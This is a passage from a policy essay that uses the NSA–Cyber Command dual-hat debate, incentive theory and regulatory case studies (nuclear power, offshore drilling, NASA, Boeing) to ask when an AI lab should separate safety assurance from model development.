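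In internal reviews, Cyber Command blamed the approval process. According to CyberScoop, one briefing called the vetting of targets "lengthy and difficult", and a briefer thought the system for checking plans against other agencies' operations was too immature to use. Cabinet-level discussions delayed some missions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (2020) that other agencies had registered formal objections, or "non-concurs", and that a review of the first 30 days found that resolving them had prevented Cyber Command from running part of the operation as designed.

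A split would have addressed few of these problems. It would not have supplied the missing staff and malware, and the CIA, the State Department and the FBI would still have objected to operations on servers in friendly countries. The NSA, with its own director, could have objected too. Rogers may well have held back some operations to protect intelligence, but the surviving records don't show how many or what they would have achieved.

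If Rogers did, he may have been right, because a few days' disruption is often not worth the loss of a long-term source. By June 2017 officials were telling the *New York Times* that Islamic State's recruiting efforts and communication hubs reappeared almost as quickly as Cyber Command took them down. Chesney concluded that the military benefits Rogers was accused of neglecting were smaller than his critics had assumed.

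Cyber Command judged its own work more favorably, reporting a "significant reduction" in the group's online campaign in an assessment quoted in The New Arab's *US military claims 'success' in hacking Islamic State propaganda machine*. Martelle pointed to independent data from Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University who tracked English-language extremist activity on Twitter. The activity rose and fell in cycles until November 2016, then dropped sharply and had not recovered when her data ended in April 2017. The timing fits Glowing Symphony, but Twitter was also removing extremist accounts and Islamic State was losing territory, so the drop can't be attributed to the operation alone.

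A brief disruption can also be very useful if it is well timed. An American general described how cyber operators interfered with communications at an Islamic State headquarters. Its leaders moved to backup command posts, revealing where they were, and American forces then struck. The disruption would have served its purpose even if communications had returned the next week. Rogers's caution therefore seems sensible for attacks on propaganda, which the group could repost elsewhere, but less so for attacks timed to support troops.

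### Operations after the elevation of 2018

Cyber Command became a unified combatant command in May 2018 but kept the same leader as the NSA. If sharing a leader had been the main reason for its slow pace, the promotion should have made little difference.

The limited public evidence suggests that operations did increase. C4ISRNET reported that one official could count Cyber Command's operations over roughly its first decade on "less than two fingers", and that a member of Congress thought the Pentagon had gone five years without an offensive one. The figures can't be exact, given Cyber Command's campaign against Islamic State, but they show how rare such operations seemed, even to insiders. Cyber Command then worked with the NSA to counter Russian interference in the 2018 midterm elections. In 2021 Nakasone told senators that Cyber Command had carried out more than two dozen operations to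 protect the 2020 election.

The elevation may have contributed little to the increase in operations. In the same year, the White House issued new rules for approving operations, and the Pentagon adopted a strategy of "defending forward", or confronting hackers outside American networks before they attack. Cyber Command's teams had also just reached full strength, and Nakasone had replaced Rogers. Any of these changes could have caused the increase. Schoka still found approvals painfully slow in April 2019, almost a year after the elevation, so he had not seen whatever improvement there was.

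The record shows that Cyber Command could become much more active without a split. It might have become even more active with its own leader, but those who want a separate leader to speed up operations now have to explain why changes to the rules, strategy and staffing would not be enough.

### The SolarWinds intrusion

In December 2020, a private security company, FireEye, revealed that hackers had entered federal networks through software from SolarWinds, a supplier that many American companies also used. Neither the NSA nor Cyber Command had noticed the breach, and critics asked whether they had missed it partly because Nakasone led both.

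Ali and Maruyama cited the failure as a reason to rethink the dual hat, but did not explain how the arrangement had caused anyone to miss the hackers. Borghard wrote that "defending forward" had increased Cyber Command's demand for detailed intelligence to support its operations, and that some people argued that meeting this demand had drawn the NSA's attention away from Russian espionage. She did not endorse that claim, but she wanted the Biden administration to investigate whether competing priorities had played a role. She thought calls for an immediate split were premature.

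Nakasone gave Congress a different explanation. He said the hackers had used internet infrastructure inside the United States, where the NSA, as a foreign intelligence agency, has no general view of activity. "We can't see all the dots," he said, according to HSToday. This explanation conveniently cleared his own leadership, but it fits the fact that the Department of Homeland Security also missed the hackers. That department has a separate leader and a system for detecting intrusions into federal networks. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette listed it with the NSA and Cyber Command as agencies that had failed.

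To test the diversion theory, an investigator would need to know which analysts the NSA moved to support Cyber Command, what they had been watching before, and whether that work would have revealed the intrusion. There is no public evidence on any of these points. SolarWinds is also not much help in deciding whether to split the two organizations, because people can easily use it to argue either side. Demchak used it to argue against a split, on the grounds that attacks on this scale called for larger and more closely integrated forces.

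### Keeping a software flaw or getting it fixed

The NSA also has an internal conflict that would remain if it were split from Cyber Command. Its spies look for software flaws to break into foreign computers, while its defenders protect American systems that often run the same software. If the agency tells the manufacturer about a flaw, everyone can install the fix, including the foreign targets. If it keeps the flaw secret, Americans remain exposed to anyone else who finds it or steals the NSA's method.

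Thieves, or perhaps a leaker, obtained NSA hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing in 2016. One exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had known about for years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the tool became public, but many organisations hadn't installed it when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world that May and June.

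GAO's list linked such leaks to the dual hat because Cyber Command's heavy use of NSA tools gives enemies more chances to discover them. Chesney accepted that every use adds some risk, but he pointed out that Cyber Command borrowed the tools because it lacked its own, which would also have been true under two leaders. He added that GAO had not tried to estimate the size of the risk.

*Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, the 2013 review group's report, recommended moving the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. Friends and enemies had once used different equipment but increasingly used the same commercial products, so exploiting a flaw conflicted more directly with fixing it. Companies might also hesitate to discuss their weaknesses with an organisation that could exploit those weaknesses for spying.

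In 2016 Rogers instead announced NSA21, a reorganisation that merged the NSA's defensive directorate with its signals intelligence directorate. He argued that defenders need to know how attackers work and that separating the two groups kept this knowledge from them. People make the same argument for the dual hat, and it has some force, because someone who breaks into networks for a living is a good judge of how to protect one.

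The merger did not last in its original form. In 2019 the NSA created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which again gave the defensive mission its own leader and public identity, and Rudd's 2026 plan includes a separate cybersecurity centre. The current and former officials who told Matishak that NSA21 had failed complained of bureaucratic confusion. They did not say that the spies had suppressed the defenders' advice, so their verdict only partly supports the review group. The way the merger was carried out may have been as much to blame as the idea itself.

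The government decides whether to disclose individual flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which includes people from outside the NSA. The process dates from 2010, and the White House published its current charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, specialists discuss the matter, and then a board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. The board includes the NSA and the CIA, but also the departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, which have more reason to care about the safety of American businesses and infrastructure. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.

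The charter directs the board to consider how widely the product is used, how much damage an attacker could do, whether anyone else is likely to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence or military operations. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review that decision every year. These rules are more specific than anything in section 1642 about settling disputes between the NSA and Cyber Command. The charter also gives the people who would be harmed by secrecy a place in the decision, which merging or separating two directorates would not do by itself.

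The NSA still has a good deal of influence. It provides the secretariat that circulates submissions and keeps the records, and because it finds many of the flaws, it supplies much of the technical information the other members rely on. The charter also lets agencies keep some flaws out of the normal process when those flaws are subject to agreements with foreign or private partners or concern sensitive operations. An agency reports these flaws directly to the board's chair, and the other departments don't vote on them.

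## Deciding whether a lab has a conflict that separation would cure

People who want to split the NSA from Cyber Command have different problems in mind, including a biased leader, an overworked one and an intelligence agency with too much power. A lab's board can avoid some of that confusion by identifying its problem before it reorganizes. It should ask whether pay or praise for measurable progress draws effort away from safety, whether one person gathers the evidence both for and against a release, and whether others would bear part of the harm the company may cause. Separation can help a lot with the first two problems, but very little with the third unless the lab also changes which harms the safety side is told to count.

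### Does rewarding progress draw effort away from safety?

Some work at a lab is easy to measure, such as improving a model's score on a coding test. Safety assurance is harder to measure, because when an evaluator spends a month looking for a dangerous ability and finds nothing, her manager can't easily tell whether she searched well or there was nothing to find.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how rewards affect a worker who has both sorts of task. In one of their examples, a teacher's pay depends on her students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect her to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

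In their theory, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer can measure the result of only one task, and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus that rises with that result. The worker enjoys her job up to a point, so on salary alone she will work a reasonable week and divide her time however the employer asks. A bonus gives her a reason to spend more of it on the measured task.

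Suppose an engineer will happily work 40 hours a week on salary, and the value of her week is the hours she spends improving a model multiplied by the hours she spends checking it. If she splits her time evenly, she produces 20 × 20, or 400 units. The lab then offers a bonus for benchmark scores. She works 50 hours, all on benchmarks, and produces 50 × 0, or zero. A smaller bonus would also end the checking, because checking still earns her nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can move her time freely, as in this case, the best bonus is zero.

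Multiplying the hours makes an unchecked model worthless, which is a strong assumption. If checking is useful but not essential, the lab can weigh the measured work a bonus adds against the checking it displaces. Let B₁ be the value of another hour of measured work, B₂ the value of another hour of checking, and *d* the hours of checking that each extra hour of measured work displaces. The best bonus depends on B₁ − *d*B₂, and the lab should shrink it further if the measurements are noisy and the worker dislikes risk. If an hour on benchmarks is worth $300, an hour of checking is worth $400 and *d* is one half, the lab should set the bonus as if benchmark work were worth $100 an hour.

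Sometimes *d* is negative, because doing one task makes the other easier. A researcher might build a tool for reading a model's reasoning and use it both to fix bugs and to catch deception. Rewarding her for capability would then also produce more safety work, so a board shouldn't assume that every capability bonus harms safety.

A lab that wants to keep its bonuses can give the two tasks to different people. Two of the engineers above, both on salary, would together spend 40 hours on each task and produce 1,600 units. If one works only on benchmarks for a bonus and the other only checks, they produce 50 × 40, or 2,000, less the cost of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise found, more generally, that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the others in a second job with weaker ones, even if the two workers are equally able.

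Some evidence suggests that companies weaken performance incentives when they can't measure work well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This doesn't show that splitting a job improves the neglected half.

A board could check for this problem by looking at what people did to earn the lab's last twenty promotions. The theory is about pay, but promotion and praise probably have similar effects. If most of the promotions were for launches and benchmark scores, and the same people are supposed to check the models, then separate staff with separate pay should help. Dropping the launch bonus might help as much and cost less. A lab can also recreate the problem inside its assurance division, for instance by rewarding evaluators for the number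 of tests they complete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that employers can't always separate quality from output. Developers will have to do some safety work however the lab arranges its staff, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the same model they are trying to make more capable. A lab can more easily separate evaluation from development.

Splitting the staff also doesn't change the incentives of the person above them. At Larkfield, the invented lab with separate development and assurance divisions, President Varga decides how much computing time each division gets. If her bonus depends on revenue, she is in the engineer's position, where only one of two tasks pays.

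### Does one person gather the evidence on both sides?

Before a release, someone has to look for signs that the model is dangerous and for signs that it is safe enough. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two people who each make the case for one side may find more than a single neutral expert who does both searches.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a short version of the theory with three possible decisions, which for a lab could be a wide release, no release, and a limited release as the default. The lab releases widely if it has only evidence of safety and withholds the model if it has only evidence of danger. If it has both or neither, it keeps to the default. The lab can't observe how hard anyone searches for evidence, and it can't write an enforceable contract that pays for it, so it has to base rewards on the decision.

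This creates a problem for a single investigator, because finding evidence on both sides leads to the same decision as finding none. Suppose each search takes $10,000 worth of effort and has a 40% chance of success. With one search, she has a 40% chance of moving the lab from its default. A second search raises that only to 48%, the chance that exactly one succeeds, because its result may cancel out the first.

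To make the second search worth her effort, the lab must promise her $125,000 for any decision other than the default. This promise will cost the lab $60,000 on average. If each search has at least a 50% chance of success, she won't make both for any reward of this kind. Rewarding her for the default would be worse, since she could earn that reward by doing nothing.

Now suppose the lab hires two people and rewards one for a wide release and the other for no release. Each has a 24% chance of earning her reward, which requires that her search succeed and her opponent's fail. A reward of about $41,700 is enough to make each of them search, and the lab pays $20,000 on average for the same evidence.

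A neutral investigator has too little reason to keep looking. She may still judge the evidence she finds better than an advocate would, as the legal scholar Stephenson (2011) noted in a review of this research. An advocate may suppress awkward evidence, distort it or duplicate work.

Developers usually want their model released, so a lab seldom has trouble finding people to argue that the model is safe. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, found that people who already favour a side cost less to motivate than impartial ones. A board should therefore ask who at the lab would benefit from showing that a model is dangerous. If nobody would, appointing an evaluator to make that case would probably produce evidence that the lab now misses.

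A lab can give evaluators credit for findings that hold up, whatever it then decides. Paying them to block launches would encourage them to exaggerate. The theory ties rewards to decisions because it assumes that nobody can base a contract on evidence, but a lab can often check the evidence by rerunning a test or watching an attack work.

Opposed investigators are less useful if they can hide what they find. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* showed that a decision-maker may then do better with one biased expert than with several, even several who favour opposite sides, because each may do less research when others are doing it too. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied experts deciding whether to share information they already have. Adding experts makes each one share less when sharing is burdensome, but more when hiding is burdensome.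 A lab that sets up opposing teams should therefore make hiding results burdensome, perhaps by automatically recording every evaluation and its result.

The case for advocates can also fail when one piece of evidence is useless without another. Suppose a board will depart from its default only if tests of the unprotected model and tests of its safeguards support the same decision. If an advocate of release runs one set of tests and an opponent runs the other, Stephenson's reasoning implies that neither has much reason to work, because each needs a matching result that the other doesn't want to supply. The lab should give both sets of tests to one team, or let each side run both.

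Beniers and colleagues also considered the timing of evidence. When one side finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright. It can only return the decision to the default, so it gives up unless it would be rewarded for that result. At a lab, an evaluator who sees strong early evidence of safety may stop looking unless her managers would also value her finding a reason to limit the release.

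One solution is to have the sides search in turn, as when a spending ministry makes its case for a budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The employer can set the second investigator's reward after seeing what the first one found, so motivating her costs less. But searching in turn takes longer or leaves less time for each search. At Larkfield, the developers had promised customers the model in ten days, so if they went first, the evaluators would probably lose most of their time.

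An advocate must also believe that her evidence could change the decision. Stephenson gives the example of a scientist who favours regulation and reports to a policymaker who doesn't. The policymaker discounts the scientist's warnings, and if she expects him to ignore them completely, she has no reason to put effort into research. An evaluator with a reputation for raising alarms could be in the same position. Lindqvist, Larkfield's head of assurance, could be too if Varga approves every launch regardless of Lindqvist's findings.

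Tirole, who helped create the theory, acknowledged in *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023) that a single agency with several missions can more easily choose between conflicting goals. Separate advocates need a referee, such as a prime minister who settles a dispute between two ministries. His argument supports separating the people who gather evidence at a lab, but somebody must still hear both sides and decide.

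### Does the company escape part of the harm?

Even a well-informed and honest lab may make a decision that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn a lab $100 million and carries a 2% chance of causing $8 billion in harm. The expected harm is $160 million, which outweighs the gain if there are no other effects.

But the lab may not pay for all the harm. If it has only $3.2 billion, it can't pay more than 40% of an $8 billion loss. Its own expected loss is then $64 million, so it expects to come out $36 million ahead. The other 60%, an expected $96 million, falls on people who had no part in the decision.

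Suppose the lab appoints a safety officer who has her own staff and budget and doesn't report to the developers. She confirms that the risk is 2%. If her job is to protect the company, she will compare $64 million with $100 million and approve the release, as the chief executive would have done. She will reach a different answer only if her mandate requires her to count the other 60%, and she will also need the authority to stop the release.

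Her independence does help if the developers have underestimated the risk. By its own accounting, the lab loses money on the release once the chance of disaster exceeds 3.125%. If the developers put the chance at 1% and she shows that it is 4%, even a selfish lab will stop. For society as a whole, though, the release stops being worthwhile at 1.25%. If the chance is between 1.25% and 3.125%, better evidence doesn't change what the lab wants to do.

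A lab that would bear only part of the harm from a disaster also has less reason to invest in safeguards. Suppose the lab could spend $50 million on safeguards that cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%.

| Choice | Expected result for the company | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguards | $100m − $64m = $36m gain | $100m − $160m = $60m loss |
| Release with the safeguards | $100m − $50m − $16m = $34m gain | $100m − $50m − $40m = $10m gain |
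| Don't release | $0 | $0 |

The company does slightly better without the safeguards, although adding them would turn a harmful release into a worthwhile one. An officer who could only block the release could still improve the outcome, because the company would rather pay for the safeguards and earn $34 million than earn nothing.

The officer's mandate should cover outsiders' gains as well as the harm to them. Customers may gain more from a model than they pay for it, and researchers may use it to find new medicines. If outsiders gained $70 million in addition to the lab's $100 million, releasing the model without the safeguards would be worthwhile on average. An officer who ignored these gains would refuse releases too often. In practice nobody knows the probabilities this precisely, so the officer will have to defend a range of estimates, but the board can still tell her in advance whose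 gains and losses to include.

Outsiders can do little to correct the company's calculation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear risks from AI systems that they can barely examine. The paper proposes independent audits with access to confidential information. An audit could correct a company's estimate of the risk, but the company would still have the same reason to go ahead unless a customer, insurer or regulator acted on the result.

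Brundage and colleagues also want governments that buy AI services to require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. If an insurer covered the whole $8 billion and charged the expected loss, the premium for the release without safeguards would be $160 million, and the company would decide against that release out of self-interest. The insurance would address the conflict without moving anyone to a different department.

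### What carries over from the dual hat

AI labs share several of the features that make the dual hat hard to split: one side borrows its tools from the other, experts are scarce, and one person settles disputes. Giving evaluators a new boss therefore won't help much while they still depend on the developers' goodwill for models and computing power.

Before allowing a split, Congress required Cyber Command to be able to acquire its own tools and access. Evaluators can't follow that example very far, because an assurance division that trained its own frontier model would become a second developer. They will always need a right of access to the developers' model.

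The best argument for the dual hat applies less well to a lab. The general has reason to weigh his two missions fairly because he answers for both. But assurance is a check on development, not a second mission, and a lab leader who controls both can shape the evidence she relies on. If 60% of the harm falls outside her company, she also has less reason than the general to be fair. The argument works better for ordinary contests over staff or machines, where she bears the consequences of whatever she gives up.

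Tirole also warns that leaders with several missions can excuse failure at one by claiming to have pursued another. This could apply to the general as well as to a lab's president. It is a reason to give the head of assurance one job and judge her on that.

The suspected biases in the two cases are also opposite. Ashton Carter's camp thought Admiral Rogers was too cautious, while people worry that a lab's leaders will release too quickly. Some defenders of the dual hat warned that an NSA director with no responsibility for Cyber Command would object to more of its operations. But at a lab, the purpose of a split is to give the cautious side more freedom to object.

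Either bias can affect what people look for, before anyone makes a decision. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes an intelligence chief who may avoid finding a terrorist target because disrupting terrorists would distract the agency from collecting intelligence. A head of development could similarly put off a test that might delay a launch. A board that wants to detect this should ask which tests evaluators proposed but never ran, as well as which findings executives overruled.

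The general also answers to a government that can overrule him. A lab's chief executive usually answers to a board, whose members may have a duty to the shareholders who profit from a release. Outside assessors have limited leverage. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. A lab therefore can't assume, as the Pentagon can, that someone higher up with wider responsibilities will catch a bad decision.

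The government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws is a better model for labs than the dual hat, because it gives a vote to departments that care about the people who would be at risk if the flaws stayed secret. A lab could likewise give someone a formal role in release decisions, with instructions to count losses outside the company.

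## Results when other industries separated safety from production

Economic theory gives reasons to separate the people who check a product from the people who make it, but no estimate of how much safer the product will become. Four American cases provide some evidence. In nuclear power and in offshore drilling, a single agency both promoted and policed the industry. At NASA, safety staff depended on the space shuttle programme they had to check, and Boeing's employees certified parts of Boeing's own aircraft on the government's behalf. Each arrangement changed after heavy criticism or a disaster. The reforms are fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to tell whether accidents became less likely.

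### Nuclear power after 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making sure it was safe. In the 1960s a growing number of critics complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work. By 1974 supporters of nuclear power also wanted to split the AEC. They probably saw that the public would not trust safety assurances from an agency trying to get more reactors built.

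President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. The NRC opened in January 1975, alongside an energy research and development agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to an official history of the breakup (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The regulator now had its own leaders, staff and budget.

The NRC (2014) later wrote that by separating the regulator from the promoter, the United States had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight". The NRC was judging itself, and credible oversight doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. In March 1979, four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff.

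The accident suggests that giving inspectors a new employer won't quickly change how they think. It doesn't show that the split was a mistake, since nobody knows how an undivided AEC would have handled the same plant.

### Offshore drilling, divided and rejoined

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012). Interior Secretary Ken Salazar concluded that MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions". If its inspectors slowed drilling, the agency would lease less seabed and collect less money.

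There was also evidence of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. The Interior Department's inspector general found that employees in a Louisiana inspection office had accepted meals and sports tickets from oil companies and gone hunting and fishing with people from the industry. One employee explained that inspectors and oil workers had grown up in the same towns and that some had been friends all their lives, friendships that reorganising the agency would not end.

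Salazar moved revenue collection to a new office in October 2010. A year later he divided the rest of the agency between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which enforced safety rules.

In his dissertation *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) argued that this explanation of the disaster was too simple. Before 1982, two agencies had shared the offshore work. They quarrelled over jurisdiction, applications piled up, and companies took oil without reporting it. A government commission estimated that the country was losing several hundred million dollars a year through poor collection of oil and gas revenue. Interior created MMS partly to reduce the delay, duplicated work and lost information that arise when separate units must cooperate.

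Carrigan also found that the revenue collectors and the offshore inspectors had little to do with each other. Revenue collection was based near Denver, while most of the offshore staff worked along the Gulf. In 2008, 69% of MMS's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana, but fewer than 1% of its accounting and budget staff did. If anything, the two groups were too separate. When companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff didn't tell the people who checked royalty payments.

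Carrigan thought MMS favoured drilling mainly because politicians and voters wanted it to, although leasing and safety staff worked closely together and one group could have influenced the other. In 1995 Congress reduced royalties to encourage drilling in deep water, and in 2006 it ordered MMS to offer 8.3 million acres for lease within a year. Offshore regulation was an important topic at 21 congressional hearings in MMS's first 13 years, but at only one in the next 15. From 1996 to 2009, the budgets for leasing and for finding oil grew by 3.7% a year, while the budget for regulation grew by 2.3%.

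Carrigan doubted that a separate regulator would have behaved very differently under this pressure, but he accepted that separation might protect officials from some of it. A separate safety agency would at least have had a director whose job included telling Congress that leasing was growing faster than inspection, though Congress might not have listened.

In 2016 GAO found that the new safety bureau's leaders had made little effort to consult experienced regional staff and had not successfully carried out their reforms, according to Petroleum News. The bureau had set up a unit to investigate problems but had no electronic system for managing its cases, so GAO couldn't easily tell whether investigations had improved. More than four years after the bureau opened, GAO was still recommending that it finish its investigation policies and develop enforcement procedures, as Oil & Gas Journal's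 *GAO* (2016) reported. Interior replied that the breakup had dealt with MMS's conflicting responsibilities. GAO mostly criticized the bureau's procedures, so its findings don't show whether drilling became safer.

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum recombined leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says the separation led to duplicate executives and computer systems and extra work coordinating the bureaus. When the department announced the plan that April, it also said the merger would speed up drilling permits (Newsday, 2026). The department responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by saying that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed the companies for operational failures. That is a weak defence, because regulators exist to catch companies' failures. Carrigan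 lists the national commission on the spill among those who thought MMS's structure had created the conditions for its failure.

Burgum kept revenue collection separate, which preserved the division Carrigan thought mattered least to safety, but he removed the one between leasing and inspection, where a conflict was more plausible. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators warned the merger could harm safety oversight. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* that senior Democrats asked GAO to examine whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. Burgum's order requires the new agency to set clear internal lines of authority for safety enforcement, so some separation may survive inside it.

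Interior Secretary Ken Salazar separated offshore leasing from safety regulation by order, and a later secretary used another order to reverse the change. Congress separated nuclear development from nuclear safety regulation by law, and that separation has lasted for more than fifty years. A lab's board that wants separate safety assurance to outlast the current chief executive should therefore consider who will have the power to undo it.

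### NASA after the Columbia disaster

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem.

After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, investigators criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left safety staff without enough people, independence or authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a "vigorous" safety organisation, but again found that safety and engineering staff lacked authority and independence. It described managers as overconfident and often bureaucratic, following layers of rules instead of the fundamentals of safety.

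The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to Spaceflight Now, this body would verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, oversee requests for waivers, which let a shuttle fly without meeting a technical requirement, and decide which events counted as anomalies. A manager who has promised a launch date has good reason to grant a waiver or to decide that falling foam is normal. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick of Flight International.

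The board also recommended that NASA's safety office have independent funding and direct authority over shuttle safety. It asked for a detailed plan before the shuttle flew again and predicted that its reforms would be "internally resisted".

NASA later gave technical authority to engineers and safety specialists who were funded and managed outside the programmes they checked. The arrangement was tested publicly in 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overrode them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

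An independent authority can be useful even if it loses its first big argument. Before Columbia's last return, engineers who wanted pictures of the possible damage didn't get them, and their worries didn't reach NASA's most senior leaders with much force. In 2006, by contrast, Griffin knew exactly who objected and why. He took the risk deliberately, and he would have had to answer for it if the launch had gone wrong.

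The shuttle made 22 more flights after Columbia, the last in 2011, without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, so any improvement might have had little to do with who reported to whom.

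### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that new aircraft are safe, but it doesn't have enough staff to check every part, so it has long let manufacturers do some of the checking. The Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which began in 2005, gave companies such as Boeing unprecedented power to certify their own designs, according to POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct. The employees in Boeing's certification unit acted on the FAA's behalf but were employed by Boeing.

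Boeing had 1,500 employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 47 staff, The Columbian reported, and only 25 of those were engineers or technical project managers.

The unit did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and Boeing increased the software's range during development. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that an FAA representative who approved design changes told investigators nobody had mentioned the changes to MCAS, although the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

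Boeing's own records showed that many of the employees who certified its aircraft worried about pressure from the company, American Machinist reported. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's process and structure did not ensure that these employees were "adequately independent", according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA's offices also failed to share information, which complete independence from Boeing would not have fixed.

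Other manufacturers had similar conflicts. A Senate Commerce Committee report on aviation whistleblowers described an engineer who had to test General Electric's engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass the tests. He said this would "cross a line that should not be crossed". An AI lab would create the same conflict if it asked one person both to test a model for dangerous abilities and to get the model through those tests by the launch date.

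The inspector general had criticised the ODA programme repeatedly before the crashes, including in 2015. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 2018 that pushed the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020, after the crashes, Congress repealed two parts of that law that had encouraged faster certification and fuller use of delegation. It also made it illegal to interfere with employees who certify aircraft for the FAA by putting undue pressure on them or giving them unrelated work.

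Congress kept delegation because the FAA would have needed far more engineers to do the work itself. The employees who do certification work therefore still depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers, and the ban on interference works only if they are willing to report their employer. The FAA later drafted an order to protect them, which AirInsight welcomed as a remedy for a serious flaw. By October 2024 the agency had issued guidance on how to report interference but was still struggling to handle allegations of undue pressure at Boeing. It also had no criteria for when to return certification powers to the company. The reform had given employees more legal protection, but it is much less clear whether they felt free to use it.

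### Scores for 144 federal agencies

Carrigan tested whether agencies with mixed duties generally do worse, since a few memorable failures can't establish that. He used ratings that White House budget officials gave to almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score from 0 to 100 for how well it had met its goals.

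| Agency's work | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and something else | 38 | 47.9 |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work did worse than both other groups. They still scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest after Carrigan controlled for their funding and whether experts considered them liberal or conservative. This supports the reformers' general suspicion of mixed duties.

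Another of his results fits their view less well. If an agency neglects safety because it cares more about production, it should do badly at regulation and better at its other work. But the combined agencies scored almost the same on both, with 49.0 for regulation and 48.2 for everything else. Having both jobs seems to have made the agencies worse at each.

One possible explanation is confusion about goals. In a government survey, 29% of staff at the average combined agency strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. Carrigan found that agencies with clearer goals tended to score better, but that this didn't explain the whole gap. He suggested that combined agencies may also struggle because their different tasks need a lot of coordination. If such an agency were split, two organisations would have to coordinate those tasks,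 which might be harder.

His follow-up, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), gives more weight to conflict. It found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. An agency has this problem if it both encourages a company to drill and fines it, but not if it inspects oil rigs and runs a museum.

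The ratings are a poor measure of safety against rare disasters. A regulator could complete every planned inspection, earn a high score and still miss the one fault that destroys a rig. The budget officials worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies with more conservative reputations got noticeably higher marks, although Carrigan tried to correct for this. His sample included only 11 agencies that did nothing but regulate. He compared different agencies rather than the same agency before and after a split, and politicians may give mixed duties to agencies whose work was already difficult. Funding, political reputation and mixed duties together explained only about 11% of the variation in scores.

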